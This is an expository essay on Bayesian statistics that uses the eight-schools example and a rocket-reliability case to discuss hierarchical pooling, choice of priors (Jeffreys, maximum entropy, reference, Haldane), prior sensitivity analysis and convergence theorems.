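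The measured effects vary no more than chance would explain. Gelman and colleagues found that complete pooling, which sets τ to 0, did slightly better than the hierarchical model at predicting each school from the other seven. They still prefer the hierarchical model because they don't believe that all eight programmes had exactly the same effect. After seeing results of 28 for school A and −3 for school C, they would be uncomfortable saying that C's programme is just as likely to be better than A's as worse. The probability that C's is better is about 0.33 with τ at 5, and 0.08 with no pooling.

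Suppose a ninth school plans to run its own programme. The best prediction is the overall mean, which is 7.9 points if τ is 5, with a standard error of 4.5. An error bar based on that standard error alone would run from −1 to 17. But this is an error bar for the average school, and the ninth school's effect will differ from the average by an amount that depends on τ. The two variances add:

4.5² + 5² = 45

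The standard deviation is therefore 6.7, and the 95% error bar runs from −5 to 21. Adding more schools would not remove the second term. If a thousand schools had taken part, we would know the mean almost exactly, but a new school's effect could still easily be 10 points above or below it.

In practice τ is also unknown. If we start with a uniform prior for τ and average over the posterior, the error bar for the ninth school widens to roughly −12 to 28. Uncertainty about τ also widens the error bars for groups with their own data. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a correction that makes the error bar about 1.6 times as wide for a baseball player two standard errors above the average.

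### When there are only a few groups

Eight schools are enough to give a rough idea of τ, but three are too few. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) repeated the analysis with only schools A, B and C. With a uniform prior, the posterior for τ had a very long tail of implausibly high values. He then tried a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off gradually, with half of its probability below 25 points. This removed most of the tail.

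Working through both models shows how much the prior matters:

| Data and prior | Median of τ | Probability that τ is above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Three schools, uniform | 23 | 14% |
| Three schools, half-Cauchy | 11 | 0.5% |
| Eight schools, uniform | 5.3 | almost 0 |
| Eight schools, half-Cauchy | 4.8 | almost 0 |

Gelman considers 100 a realistic upper limit for τ on this test, so the uniform prior gives a 14% probability to unrealistically high values. The choice of prior also changes the predictions. With three schools, the pooled estimate for school A is 23 points if τ is 23 and 17 points if τ is 11.

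A poorly chosen prior can dominate the result even with eight schools. Many analysts used an inverse-gamma prior for the variance τ² because they thought it was neutral, but Gelman showed that it forced τ towards zero and so pooled the schools too strongly. He recommended a uniform prior for five or more groups and a prior such as the half-Cauchy for fewer, though statisticians have since proposed other defaults.

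With only one or two groups, a uniform prior does not produce a valid posterior. The engineer has this problem if she looks only at the builder's own rockets. The builder has flown only one earlier version, so she can't tell from its record how much success rates change from one version to the next.

### Discounting the old rocket's record

For launch (b), the engineer can start with Beta(15, 7), the posterior for the twenty first launches of other versions. She then adds the old rocket's ten successes, counting each as a fraction w of a flight, like β in Huttegger's rule. In terms of Bayes' theorem, she raises the likelihood θ¹⁰ to the power w, which gives θ^(10w). Statisticians call a prior built this way a power prior. The predictive probability is

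(15 + 10w) / (22 + 10w)

This is 68% if w is 0, 74% if w is 0.5 and 78% if w is 1. Even at full weight, the ten successes raise the figure by only about 10 percentage points, because they are added to 22 counts from other rockets.

Those 22 counts should probably have less influence. Beta(15, 7) has a standard deviation of 0.10, which measures uncertainty about the average success rate of new versions. Like the ninth school, an individual version can differ from the average. We can't tell by how much from the twenty launches, because each version flew only once. Fourteen successes in 20 would be equally likely whether every version had a success rate of 0.70 or 70% of versions always succeeded and the rest always failed.

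Suppose versions with longer records show that true rates vary with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Beta(3, 1.4) has that spread and the same mean as Beta(15, 7), and it makes the old rocket's record count for much more:

| Prior for the redesigned rocket | w = 0 | w = ½ | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new versions share one rate: Beta(15, 7) | 68% | 74% | 78% |
| Rates vary between versions: Beta(3, 1.4) | 68% | 85% | 90% |

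To justify a weight, the engineer needs to know how much redesigns usually change a rocket's success rate. Call the typical change δ (delta). The old rocket's frequency is then an uncertain guide to the new rate for two reasons, its own squared standard error σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single flight and n the number of flights, and the squared change δ². A reasonable weight is the share that comes from the standard error:

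w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + δ²)

If the old rocket's true rate is about 0.90, σ² is 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09. With ten flights, w is 0.91 if δ, the typical change in the rate after a redesign, is 0.03, about 0.5 if δ is 0.095, and 0.18 if δ is 0.20. To estimate δ, she could compare the records of many rockets before and after a redesign and subtract the variation that chance would produce. A refined guidance program should have a smaller δ than a new stage.

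Because w shrinks as the old record grows, this formula avoids the distortion that a constant β causes after many flights. With δ at 0.095, the old rocket's record would count as at most about ten flights, however long it grew. Starting from Beta(15, 7), if the old rocket had succeeded on 900 of 1,000 flights, launch (b) would get a probability of 0.75 with this formula and 0.89 with a constant weight of one half.

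Forecasters can discount old data in the same way when a process changes gradually. Suppose each flight counts for 10% less than the one after it. A rocket with three failures in ten flights has a 0.67 chance of success on its next flight under Laplace's rule, whatever the order. With discounting, the chance is 0.73 if the first three flights failed and 0.56 if the last three did. Forecasters can choose the discount by checking which rate would have best predicted later flights of similar rockets, since a steep discount discards useful data if the process is stable.

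### Carrying a result to a different population

Sometimes the forecaster knows exactly how the new cases differ from the sample. Of the twenty first launches, 40% had new upper-stage engines. Half of those succeeded, and so did 83% of the others. Suppose an insurer expects 80% of next year's first launches to have new engines. The insurer can keep the success rate for each type and change only the mix:

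0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.83 = 0.57

The original mix gives 0.70. In general, if z stands for the variable that differs, the formula is

P(success in the new population) = sum over z of P(success | z) × P(z in the new population)

The reweighted figure is less certain because it depends mostly on eight launches. Its standard error is about 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the original mix. For launch (b) alone, the chance of a new engine is 100%, so reweighting gives 0.50, the frequency in the narrow reference class. The engineer could improve on this by pooling the two success rates before reweighting them. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (Oganisian and Roy, 2020) recommends partial pooling when some subgroups contain few people.

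The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when such a transfer is valid. The success rate within each type must be the same in both populations. If next year's new engines burn a fuel that no earlier engine used, the rate of 0.50 may not apply to them, and changing the mix can't correct for that. Every type in the new population must also appear in the sample. The old rocket never carried a heavy load, so no reweighting of its ten flights can produce a success rate for heavy loads. Oganisian and Roy describe a similar condition, called positivity, for estimating the effect of a treatment. If doctors never give a drug to patients over a certain age, their records contain no evidence of how it works in those patients.

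The forecaster also has to know why the populations differ. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers want to apply the result of a study in Los Angeles to New York. The effect depends on age, but the researchers recorded only language skills, which vary with age. If New Yorkers have different language skills because their ages differ, the result needs adjusting. But if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the original result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. The data on language skills can look the same in both situations, so the researchers need outside knowledge to tell them apart.

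## Choosing a prior when little is known

Every Bayesian calculation needs a starting distribution, called a prior. So far the engineer has used a flat prior for launch (a), mainly because it is simple. Engineers with other priors could see the same ten successes and put the chance that flight eleven fails anywhere from 0% to 22%. Ten flights are too few to show which prior is right. Philosophers call the question of which priors are acceptable the problem of the priors.

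Nearly all Bayesians accept coherence, the requirement that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. The best-known argument for it is about betting. Suppose an engineer gives a launch a 0.75 probability of success and a 0.30 probability of failure. She should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the launch succeeds, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it fails. If she buys both, she pays $105 and gets back $100 whatever happens. Coherence rules out such combinations of probabilities, but it allows all the priors that lead to answers between 0% and 22%.

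### Subjective, objective and forward-looking Bayesians

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Bayesians into three camps according to what they require of a prior besides coherence.

Subjective Bayesians require only that a prior be coherent. They argue that people have different background opinions and that it would be wrong to make them all adopt the same one at once. Some compare their theory to deductive logic, which tests whether a conclusion follows but does not supply the premises. But, as Williamson pointed out, a person can have a coherent prior and never learn from the sample. Subjective Bayesians can prove that, under certain conditions, people's opinions will converge as they share more evidence, but this may take far more than ten flights.

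Objective Bayesians hold that a prior should be free from bias, so we should spread probability evenly unless we have a reason not to. If a die looks symmetrical and we know nothing else about it, they think we ought to give each face a probability of 1/6, whereas subjective Bayesians think this is allowed but not required. The main difficulty is that there are many ways to spread probability evenly, and they give different priors.

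Forward-looking Bayesians imagine evidence that might come in, decide what someone who saw it should believe, and choose a prior that leads to those beliefs. Some want the hypothesis that best explains the evidence to end up most probable, though the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that this conflicts with the basic Bayesian rules. Others want a prior under which the posterior would eventually settle on the truth, whatever the truth is, but this second requirement concerns only the long run. The priors Beta(100, 1), Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 100) would all eventually lead to the rocket's true success rate, but after ten successes they give failure probabilities of 0.9%, 8% and 90%.

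An engineer who needs a number after ten flights will therefore get most help from the objective camp, which has proposed definite rules.

### The principle of indifference and the cube factory

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference. It works well when the list of possibilities is obvious, as when a prize is behind one of three doors, but it can give contradictory answers when the possibilities form a continuous range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates this with an example adapted from van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and we know nothing else about them. The problem is to find the probability that a cube's sides are at most half a foot long.

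- If we spread probability evenly over side length, the answer is 1/2.
- The area of a face lies between 0 and 1 square foot, and a half-foot side gives an area of 1/4. If we spread probability evenly over area, the answer is 1/4.
- The volume lies between 0 and 1 cubic foot, and a half-foot side gives a volume of 1/8. If we spread probability evenly over volume, the answer is 1/8.

The engineer has the same problem with the rocket. A flat prior over the success rate θ gives a probability of 1/2 that the rate is above 0.5. She could just as well choose a flat prior over θ², the chance of two successes in a row. That gives a probability of 3/4 that the rate is above 0.5, and after ten successes it puts the chance of failure at 1/13, compared with 1/12 under the flat prior over θ. She might also measure reliability by the logarithm of the odds, as many statistical models do. A flat prior on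 that scale is Beta(0, 0), which puts the chance of failure after ten successes at zero.

The philosopher Roger White defended the principle in 2010. The paradox depends on two judgements: that our evidence favours no length over any other, and that it favours no volume over any other. White argued that these judgements contradict each other even without the principle, so at least one is mistaken and the principle is not to blame. Even if White is right, the engineer still has to find out which judgement is mistaken.

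The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that if changing the units turns a problem into an equivalent one, the prior should stay the same when the units change. For a length x, this leads to a prior proportional to 1/x, which gives the same answer whether a square is described by its side or its area. If the side is between 1 and 4 cm, the probability that it is below 2 cm is ln 2 / ln 4, or 1/2. In terms of area, the same event is an area below 4 cm² in a range from 1 to 16 cm², with a probability of ln 4 / ln 16, which is also 1/2. But this prior gives no answer for the cube factory, because the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 is infinite.

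### Jeffreys's rule, maximum entropy and reference priors

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same beliefs on every scale. It makes the prior proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how well the data can be expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. For a single flight it is 1/[θ(1−θ)], so the prior is proportional to

θ^(−1/2) × (1−θ)^(−1/2)

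which is Beta(½, ½). If the engineer switches from θ to some other measure φ, the information is multiplied by (dθ/dφ)² and its square root by |dθ/dφ|. A probability density changes by exactly this second factor when we change scale, so the rule leads to the same beliefs whether she works with θ, θ² or the log odds.

Jeffreys's rule depends on how the experimenter planned to collect the data, and *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) notes that some Bayesians object to this. Suppose a rocket succeeds nine times and then fails on its tenth flight. If the builder had planned exactly ten flights, the rule gives a chance of 1.5/11, or 14%, that the next flight fails. If the builder had planned to fly until the first failure, the Fisher information is different, so the prior becomes Beta(½, 0) and the chance is 1/10.5, or 10%. Bayesians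 usually consider it an advantage that they can ignore why an experiment stopped, but they lose this advantage if they use Jeffreys's rule.

Jeffreys's rule works worst with many unknown quantities. *Overall Objective Priors* (2015) describes a case with 998 empty categories and a few observations in others. The rule adds half an imaginary observation to every category. If there were two other categories and three real observations, the empty categories would hold 499 of the 503 real and imaginary observations, so the next observation would have a 99% probability of falling in one of them. The paper does not recommend the rule for any problem with several unknowns. According to *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010), Jeffreys saw the difficulty himself and suggested a separate remedy in almost every such example he analysed.

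Under Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, the forecaster chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the known facts. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Suppose a launch can end in success, partial failure or total failure, and the forecaster knows only that success has a probability of 0.70. The highest-entropy distribution splits the remaining 0.30 evenly, so each kind of failure has a probability of 0.15.

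The result depends on which possibilities she lists. If she applies the principle to the 2,048 patterns of eleven flights, she gets a prior under which ten successes don't change her forecast for the eleventh. If she applies it to the twelve possible totals and judges the flights exchangeable, she gets Laplace's rule. For a continuous quantity, entropy also changes with the scale. Jaynes corrected this by measuring entropy relative to a base distribution. But with no other facts, the principle returns that base distribution, as *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) points out, so the forecaster must already know how to represent ignorance.

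José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979. A reference prior is chosen so that the data will, on average, move the posterior as far as possible from the prior, which keeps the prior's influence small by a definite measure. For a single unknown rate it usually agrees with Jeffreys's rule, so it gives launch (a) the same answer. With several unknowns, the forecaster has to handle them one at a time in order of importance, and *On a Class of Objective Priors from Scoring Rules* (2017) notes that a different order can give a different prior. Reference priors are also often hard to compute, as Van Biesbroeck (2024) notes in *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference*. Their definition is based on what one would learn if the experiment were repeated endlessly, which is a questionable standard when the forecaster has only ten flights.

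In their review of the field, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), Kass and Wasserman concluded that Jeffreys's rule and its variants are reasonable choices when data are plentiful, but that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. They also reported that Jeffreys gradually came to see his priors as conventions rather than the one correct representation of ignorance. Conventions are useful because two engineers who follow the same one will get the same answer from the same data, but their agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

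### Norton's argument that no prior represents ignorance

Norton (2008) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that these rules fail because they attempt something impossible. He begins with a puzzle by the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over this ratio, the chance that there is more wine than water is 1/3. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of wine to water, which also lies between 1/2 and 2, the chance is 2/3. The two descriptions are symmetric, so any reason for choosing one would be an equally good reason for choosing the other, whereas with the cubes someone might find a reason to prefer length to volume.

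A prior proportional to 1/x treats wine and water alike, and gives 1/2. But Norton shows that greater ignorance creates more symmetries than any prior can respect. Suppose we know only that a number x is between 0 and 1. If we relabel it as 1 − x, our ignorance is the same, so x should be as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. We could also relabel it as 1 − √(2x − x²). This change is also reversible, and it turns the values below 0.5 into the values above 0.134, so x should be as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Both can be true only if the chance that x is between 0.134 and 0.5 is zero. Repeating the argument with other cut-off points leaves no probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

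Norton concludes that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance. A completely ignorant person would believe every claim that logic leaves open equally, so they would believe "the rocket will fail" exactly as much as "the rocket will fail or it will rain". Probabilities can't behave like this in general, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims must add up to the probability that one of them is true.

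The engineer can reply that she knows x is a success rate, and that she has no reason to respect the second relabelling because it means nothing for success rates. Norton would accept this, since he allows equal probabilities when we know enough to say which possibilities to treat equally. But then her knowledge is what justifies the prior, and she should check whether the prior matches it. A flat prior over θ gives a 99% probability that the rocket's failure rate is above 1%. That would be right for a coin picked at random from a collection in which every bias is equally common, but it is a substantial claim about rockets, and she would need evidence for it. Some philosophers respond by replacing the single prior with a set of priors.

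### Five priors for launch (a)

The table shows the chance that the rocket's next flight fails under five priors. The prior in the last row is based on the first launches of 20 other versions, 14 of which succeeded.

| Prior | Before any flight | After one success | After ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0, 0), flat over the log odds | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Jeffreys's rule, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 25% | 4.5% |
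| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Half the weight on "never fails", half uniform | 25% | 11% | 0.7% |
| Record of other first launches, Beta(15, 7) | 32% | 30% | 22% |

One could argue that four of the five priors assume little, yet the failure probabilities they give range from zero to one in twelve. If an insurer set the premium on a $100 million rocket equal to the expected loss, it would charge $8.3 million under the uniform prior, $4.5 million under Jeffreys's, $0.7 million under the fourth prior and nothing under Beta(0, 0).

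The engineer can reject some of these priors by looking at the other columns. Under Beta(0, 0), a single success makes the next one certain, which is implausible for a rocket. This prior is also improper: the area under its curve is infinite, so the curve can't be rescaled to an area of 1. An improper prior is harmless if the posterior is proper, but after ten successes and no failures the posterior is improper too, so the formula that gives the 0% is not valid here. Bernardo (1997) thinks any rule for choosing priors should first be required to give a proper posterior. He mentions analysts who used simulation software without checking this and got attractive plots of posterior distributions that did not exist.

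The 22% is too high for different reasons. It assumes the rocket has the same success rate as every other new version, so the rocket's own ten flights count for less than the other versions' twenty. If rates vary between versions, as the earlier section supposed, the prior is Beta(3, 1.4) and the answer falls to 9.7%. The other versions' record also covers only first launches, which are riskier than eleventh launches.

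The two standard priors start at a 50% chance of failure, although fewer than a third of first launches failed. They carry so little weight that the resulting error is limited. A prior that also counts as two flights but expects 30% of them to fail, Beta(1.4, 0.6), gives a 5% chance of failure after ten successes. So an engineer who uses what she knows about rockets will probably estimate between 4% and 10%, which includes the 7% in the FAA's 2005 table.

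### Haldane's rule and universal laws

The fourth prior, which gives half its weight to "never fails", addresses the weakness that Broad noticed in Laplace's rule. The rule gives zero probability to the claim that the rocket will never fail, because however long the record, the probability of an unbroken run of further successes falls towards zero as the run gets longer. No number of successes can raise it. "Never fails" corresponds to the single point θ = 1, and a smooth curve has no area above a single point, so the prior probability is zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability, so it stays at zero. Every Beta prior with positive a and b also gives "never fails" zero probability, and so does Carnap's rule.

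This matters for scientific laws, though hardly for rockets. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2014 computers had confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Under Laplace's rule, the next even number is then almost certain to obey the conjecture, but the probability that the conjecture is true is still zero. Jeffreys wrote that such results do "not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

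In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a solution. Give the law a probability of 1/2 at the start, and spread the other half evenly over all success rates. For launch (a), the calculation goes like this:

1. If the rocket never fails, ten successes were certain. If its rate is spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten successes had a probability of 1/11.
2. The evidence therefore favours "never fails" by 11 to 1. Since the two hypotheses started equal, "never fails" now has a probability of 11/12.
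3. The next flight can fail only if "never fails" is false, which has a probability of 1/12. In that case Laplace's rule applies, and the chance of failure is another 1/12.
4. The chance that flight eleven fails is 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144, or 0.7%.

Under Haldane's rule, the chance of an exception on the next trial after n successes is 1/(n+2)², compared with 1/(n+2) under Laplace's. The two rules differ even more over long runs. After ten successes, the probability that the next hundred flights all succeed is 0.92 under Haldane's rule, compared with 0.10 under Laplace's. Wagenmakers and colleagues found an error in Haldane's original formula, which gives twice the correct chance of failure when the law has a prior probability of 1/2.

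The rule suits some subjects much better than others. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan explained why in 1847. He regarded Laplace's probabilities as minimum values for people who know nothing except the count. Someone who already believes that uniform laws govern a kind of phenomenon can learn as much from one case as others would from many. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about wax, but chemists have it about bismuth, so it makes sense for them to give real weight to the idea that all bismuth samples melt at the same temperature.

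Step 2 gives a 92% probability that this rocket would never fail, however many times it flew, which no engineer would accept. If an engineer instead gave "never fails" a starting probability of 1%, ten successes would raise it to 10%, and the chance of failure on the next flight would be 7.5%, close to Laplace's answer. The prior in Step 2 can also produce abrupt changes. A failure on flight eleven would rule out "never fails" and raise the chance of failure on the next flight from 0.7% to 2/13, or 15%.

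### Why a flat prior can overstate the evidence

Gelman argues that a flat prior, which people often choose because it seems cautious, often leads to conclusions that are too strong. Suppose a study's estimate of a treatment effect is one standard error above zero. Chance alone typically produces an error of that size, so the study is weak evidence of anything. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on the estimate, and about 84% of its area lies above zero, so the analyst would have to offer odds of about 5 to 1 that the effect is positive.

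Gelman's main example is a study which found that 56% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 48% of other parents' children. After a correction for the number of comparisons the researcher could have made, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 20% of the time. With a flat prior, this implies a 90% probability that attractive parents really have more daughters. But many studies of sex ratios show that factors such as the mother's age change the share of girls by less than half a percentage point. With a prior centred on zero that reflects how small these effects are, the probability falls to around 60%.

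A flat prior leads the analyst to overstate the evidence because it makes a difference of 20 points as plausible as one of 0.2 points. Nearly all of its weight is on large effects, so the analyst takes a noisy estimate as evidence of a large effect in the same direction. Adding real information weakens the conclusion because the flat prior was itself a strong assumption.

Some readers of Gelman's article disagreed. One argued that 90% is the correct answer for a person whose only information is this study, and that Gelman disbelieved it because he knew more. That is true, but anyone who studies sex ratios also knows more. Another reader thought that judging a study by one's prior is confirmation bias. He or she wanted researchers to report how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another and let readers supply their own priors. Gelman replied that he was not recommending that anyone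 ignore data. He objected that if researchers routinely made such 90% claims, fewer than 90% of the claims would be true.

The same thing happens with the new upper-stage engines. If the engineer puts flat priors on the success rates with and without a new engine, the 20 first launches lead to a 94% probability that rockets with new engines are less reliable, or odds of nearly 15 to 1. Yet the record is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least as many new-engine failures 14% of the time. If she instead expects a new engine to shift the success rate by about 10 percentage points, in either direction, the probability is about 76%, or odds of 3 to 1.

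### Weakly informative priors and expert elicitation

A weakly informative prior gives little probability to values that nobody familiar with the subject would take seriously, and otherwise adds as little information as possible. The half-Cauchy prior for the differences between coaching programmes was one example. According to Gelman, effects studied in epidemiology usually multiply the odds of an illness by between 0.37 and 2.7. With a prior that puts most of its weight in that range, a small study would not lead to the conclusion that a food makes a disease fifty times more likely.

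Such priors deliberately leave out part of what people know. This makes them easier to defend to a sceptic and limits the harm an overconfident expert can do. With only ten flights, though, the omitted knowledge may be more informative than the data. *Reference Analysis* accepts weakly informative priors as approximations to the prior that would reflect everything a person knows, but warns that simple flat priors often hide assumptions that dominate the result.

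Eliciting a prior means questioning experts to find out what they believe and turning the answers into a distribution. *Reference Analysis* calls this a formidable task, especially in models with many quantities that have no simple meaning. Few rocket engineers could say what a and b should be in a Beta distribution. It is easier to ask them about launches, much as a forward-looking Bayesian would:

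- What is the chance that a new version fails on its first flight? Suppose the expert answers 30%.
- If it succeeded ten times in a row, what would the chance of failure be on the next flight? Suppose the answer is 10%.

The answers require b/(a+b) = 0.30 and b/(a+b+10) = 0.10. Solving these gives a + b = 5, so the prior is Beta(3.5, 1.5). Asking the expert a further question can test whether this prior fits. Under it, if the first flight fails, the chance that the second also fails is 2.5/6, or 42%. If the expert says 70%, perhaps because a failed first flight often reveals a design fault, then either one of the answers should be rechecked or a Beta distribution is the wrong shape.

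Several experts will usually disagree, and one of Gelman's readers doubted whether an average of very different priors is worth anything. The result depends on how one averages. Suppose one expert's prior is Beta(9, 1) and another's is Beta(3, 3). Averaging the counts gives Beta(6, 2), and a failure probability of 11% after ten successes. The engineer could instead give each expert a probability of 1/2 of being right and update those probabilities as well. The first expert's prior made ten successes about 22 times as probable as the second's did, so the first expert now gets 96% of the weight, and the chance of failure is 5.6%. This method favors the expert who predicted the record better, but after only ten flights it gives the other almost no weight, which is reasonable only if the engineer believes that one of the two priors is about right.

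### Setting the prior after seeing the data

By definition, a prior comes before the data. The blogger dynomight argues that in practice it is often better to write it down afterwards, because people can't tell in advance which possibilities they will need to distinguish. Dynomight's example is whether aliens are visiting Earth. Suppose someone starts at 50%, then learns that there are grainy videos and pilots' reports but no clear pictures. This evidence seems about equally surprising with or without aliens, so the probability stays at 50%, which dynomight finds absurd.

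Dynomight then divides the possibilities more finely:

| Possibility | Prior | Fits the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people rarely imagine things | 41% | No |
| No aliens, and people often imagine things | 9% | Yes |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 49% | No |
| Aliens who allow only blurry videos | 1% | Yes |

The prior probability of aliens is still 50%, but only the second and fourth possibilities fit the evidence. The odds are 9 to 1 against aliens, so their probability falls to 10%. The first analysis got the likelihood wrong. If there are aliens, there is only a 1 in 50 chance that they are the kind who would produce this evidence, while if there are none, there is a 9 in 50 chance that people are the kind who would. Before seeing the videos, nobody would have thought of a category for aliens who allow only blurry videos.

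One commenter objected that a prior chosen in this way depends on the data, so the method loses the guarantees that make Bayesian reasoning attractive, including protection against sure losses. The evidence can also be counted twice, first to suggest the prior and then to update it. Dynomight answered that the post did not recommend double counting, and in principle readers are meant to judge how plausible each category would have seemed before they saw any evidence. But that is hard to judge once they know how things turned out. The figures of 9% and 1% determine the result, and dynomight chose them after finding the first answer absurd.

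Double counting can nearly halve the rocket's estimated failure probability. Suppose the engineer sees ten successes, decides that the rocket is reliable, and chooses Beta(11, 1) as her prior. If she then updates on the same ten flights, she gets Beta(21, 1) and a failure probability of 4.5% instead of 8.3%, as if the rocket had flown twenty times. Pooling has a milder version of this problem when the analyst uses the same data to estimate the spread between groups and to update the prior, which is one reason the error bars on pooled estimates need widening.

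The commenter recommended splitting the data, so that one part suggests the categories and the other part updates them. This works well with thousands of cases, but splitting ten flights in half leaves only five for updating, and five successes with a flat prior give a failure probability of 14%. The engineer can instead keep the original model alongside the new one, give each some probability, and average their predictions, so that she doesn't adopt the new model merely because the data suggested it. She can also take her new categories from the flight record but estimate their probabilities from other data. If she notices after ten flights that every payload was light, she can add "fails more often with heavy loads" to her list of possibilities and estimate how common that problem is from other builders' rockets.

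## Measuring how much of the answer comes from the prior

An engineer who reports a single figure for launch (a) doesn't show how much of it she chose. Default priors don't avoid this. Demortier, Jain and Prosper (2018), in *Reference priors for high energy physics*, recommend them for particle physics but regard their results as preliminary when data are few. They advise analysts to change the prior, see how far the result moves, and then decide whether to collect more data. Statisticians call this prior sensitivity analysis. For launch (a), it has four steps:

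1. State the prior's weight in equivalent cases. A Beta(a, b) prior counts as a + b flights, so after n real flights its share of the prediction is (a+b)/(a+b+n). After ten flights, the share is 17% for the uniform prior, 33% for the expert's Beta(3.5, 1.5) and 69% for Beta(15, 7).
2. Recompute the answer under priors that informed people might hold. Jeffreys's prior gives a 4.5% chance of failure, Beta(1.4, 0.6) gives 5%, the uniform prior 8.3%, Beta(3, 1.4) 9.7% and the expert's prior 10%.
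3. Report the range, 4.5% to 10%, beside the preferred figure.
4. Find how much more data would bring the answers together. If the rocket never fails, the highest and lowest come within one percentage point of each other after 93 flights.

It helps to state the decision that depends on the answer. Suppose the operator will carry a crew once the chance of failure is 2% or less. That takes 24 straight successes under Jeffreys's prior and 70 under the expert's. If the record is between 24 and 69 straight successes, engineers who use different priors will disagree about whether to carry a crew.

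The analyst should also vary any limits placed on the unknown quantity. Demortier and colleagues describe a common way of setting an upper limit on how often collisions produce a new particle, using a flat prior that leads to an improper posterior. The problem often goes unnoticed because the computation cuts the posterior off at some high value. An analyst could detect it by moving the cut-off and seeing the answer change.

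### A hundred successes in a hundred flights

The table applies the five priors from the previous section to longer records. The last column shows the effect of a single failure.

| Prior | 10 successes in 10 | 100 in 100 | 99 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Half the weight on "never fails" | 0.7% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| Jeffreys's rule, Beta(½, ½) | 4.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 8.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
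| Record of other first launches, Beta(15, 7) | 22% | 5.7% | 6.6% |

Increasing the number of successes from ten to a hundred shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest answers from 22 percentage points to 6, which may be small enough for someone choosing between two rockets. But the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest one above zero grows from about 32 to about 600.

After n flights with no failures, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a failure probability of b/(a+b+n). The flights affect only n, and the numerator b comes entirely from the prior. As n grows, the ratio between two engineers' answers approaches the ratio of their values of b. For Beta(15, 7) and Jeffreys's prior, that limit is 14, and more successes will not reduce it.

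The choice of prior matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a regulator will accept a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. An engineer who puts half her prior probability on "never fails" reaches that threshold after 98 straight successes. An engineer with Jeffreys's prior needs 4,999, and one with a uniform prior needs 9,998.

With one failure in the hundred flights, all five answers fall between 1% and 6.6%. The answers therefore get closer in ratio as failures accumulate, while a long record without failures helps much less. People who estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened have no failures to learn from, so they should expect their priors to matter however long the record is.

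### Theorems about convergence

Bayesians often reply that enough data will "wash out" the prior. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a theorem of this kind in 1949. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, sets out the conditions, which are roughly these:

- The true value of the unknown quantity is itself a draw from the prior.
- Given that value, the cases are independent and all follow the same distribution.
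- Different values lead to different distributions, so that endless data could tell them apart.

Then, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates around the true value as cases accumulate.

The proof combines two ideas. First, a Bayesian can't expect her own forecast to move in a particular direction. With a uniform prior and ten successes, the engineer's forecast is 11/12. A success would raise it to 12/13 and a failure would lower it to 11/13, and the average of these, weighted by 11/12 and 1/12, is still 11/12. This property makes the sequence of forecasts a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Second, endless flights would reveal the true rate, because the share of successes would converge to it. The forecast therefore converges to the true rate.

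Critics object to the first condition. Without it, the theorem guarantees convergence only for a set of values that has a prior probability of 1. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives all her probability to one value. The theorem applies to her, yet a million heads would not change her mind. Miller replies that this is a badly chosen prior. If the prior covers every value and the model has a finite number of unknowns, the exceptions are negligible in total size. But Miller concedes that the theorem can't be used to tell whether any particular value is an exception. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) also describes this as a major drawback.

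For a simple success rate, the engineer can see without the theorem that her forecast, (a+s)/(a+b+n), approaches the observed frequency as n grows, whatever a and b are. The second condition concerns her more. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which convergence fails because the cases are independent but don't all follow the same distribution. Similarly, if a flaw can affect only a rocket's first three flights, the next thousand flights provide no further information about it.

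Suppose two forecasters see the same data, and the first gives an event zero probability whenever the second does. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the first forecaster is then certain that their forecasts will converge, for the next flight and every other future event. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition is essentially necessary.

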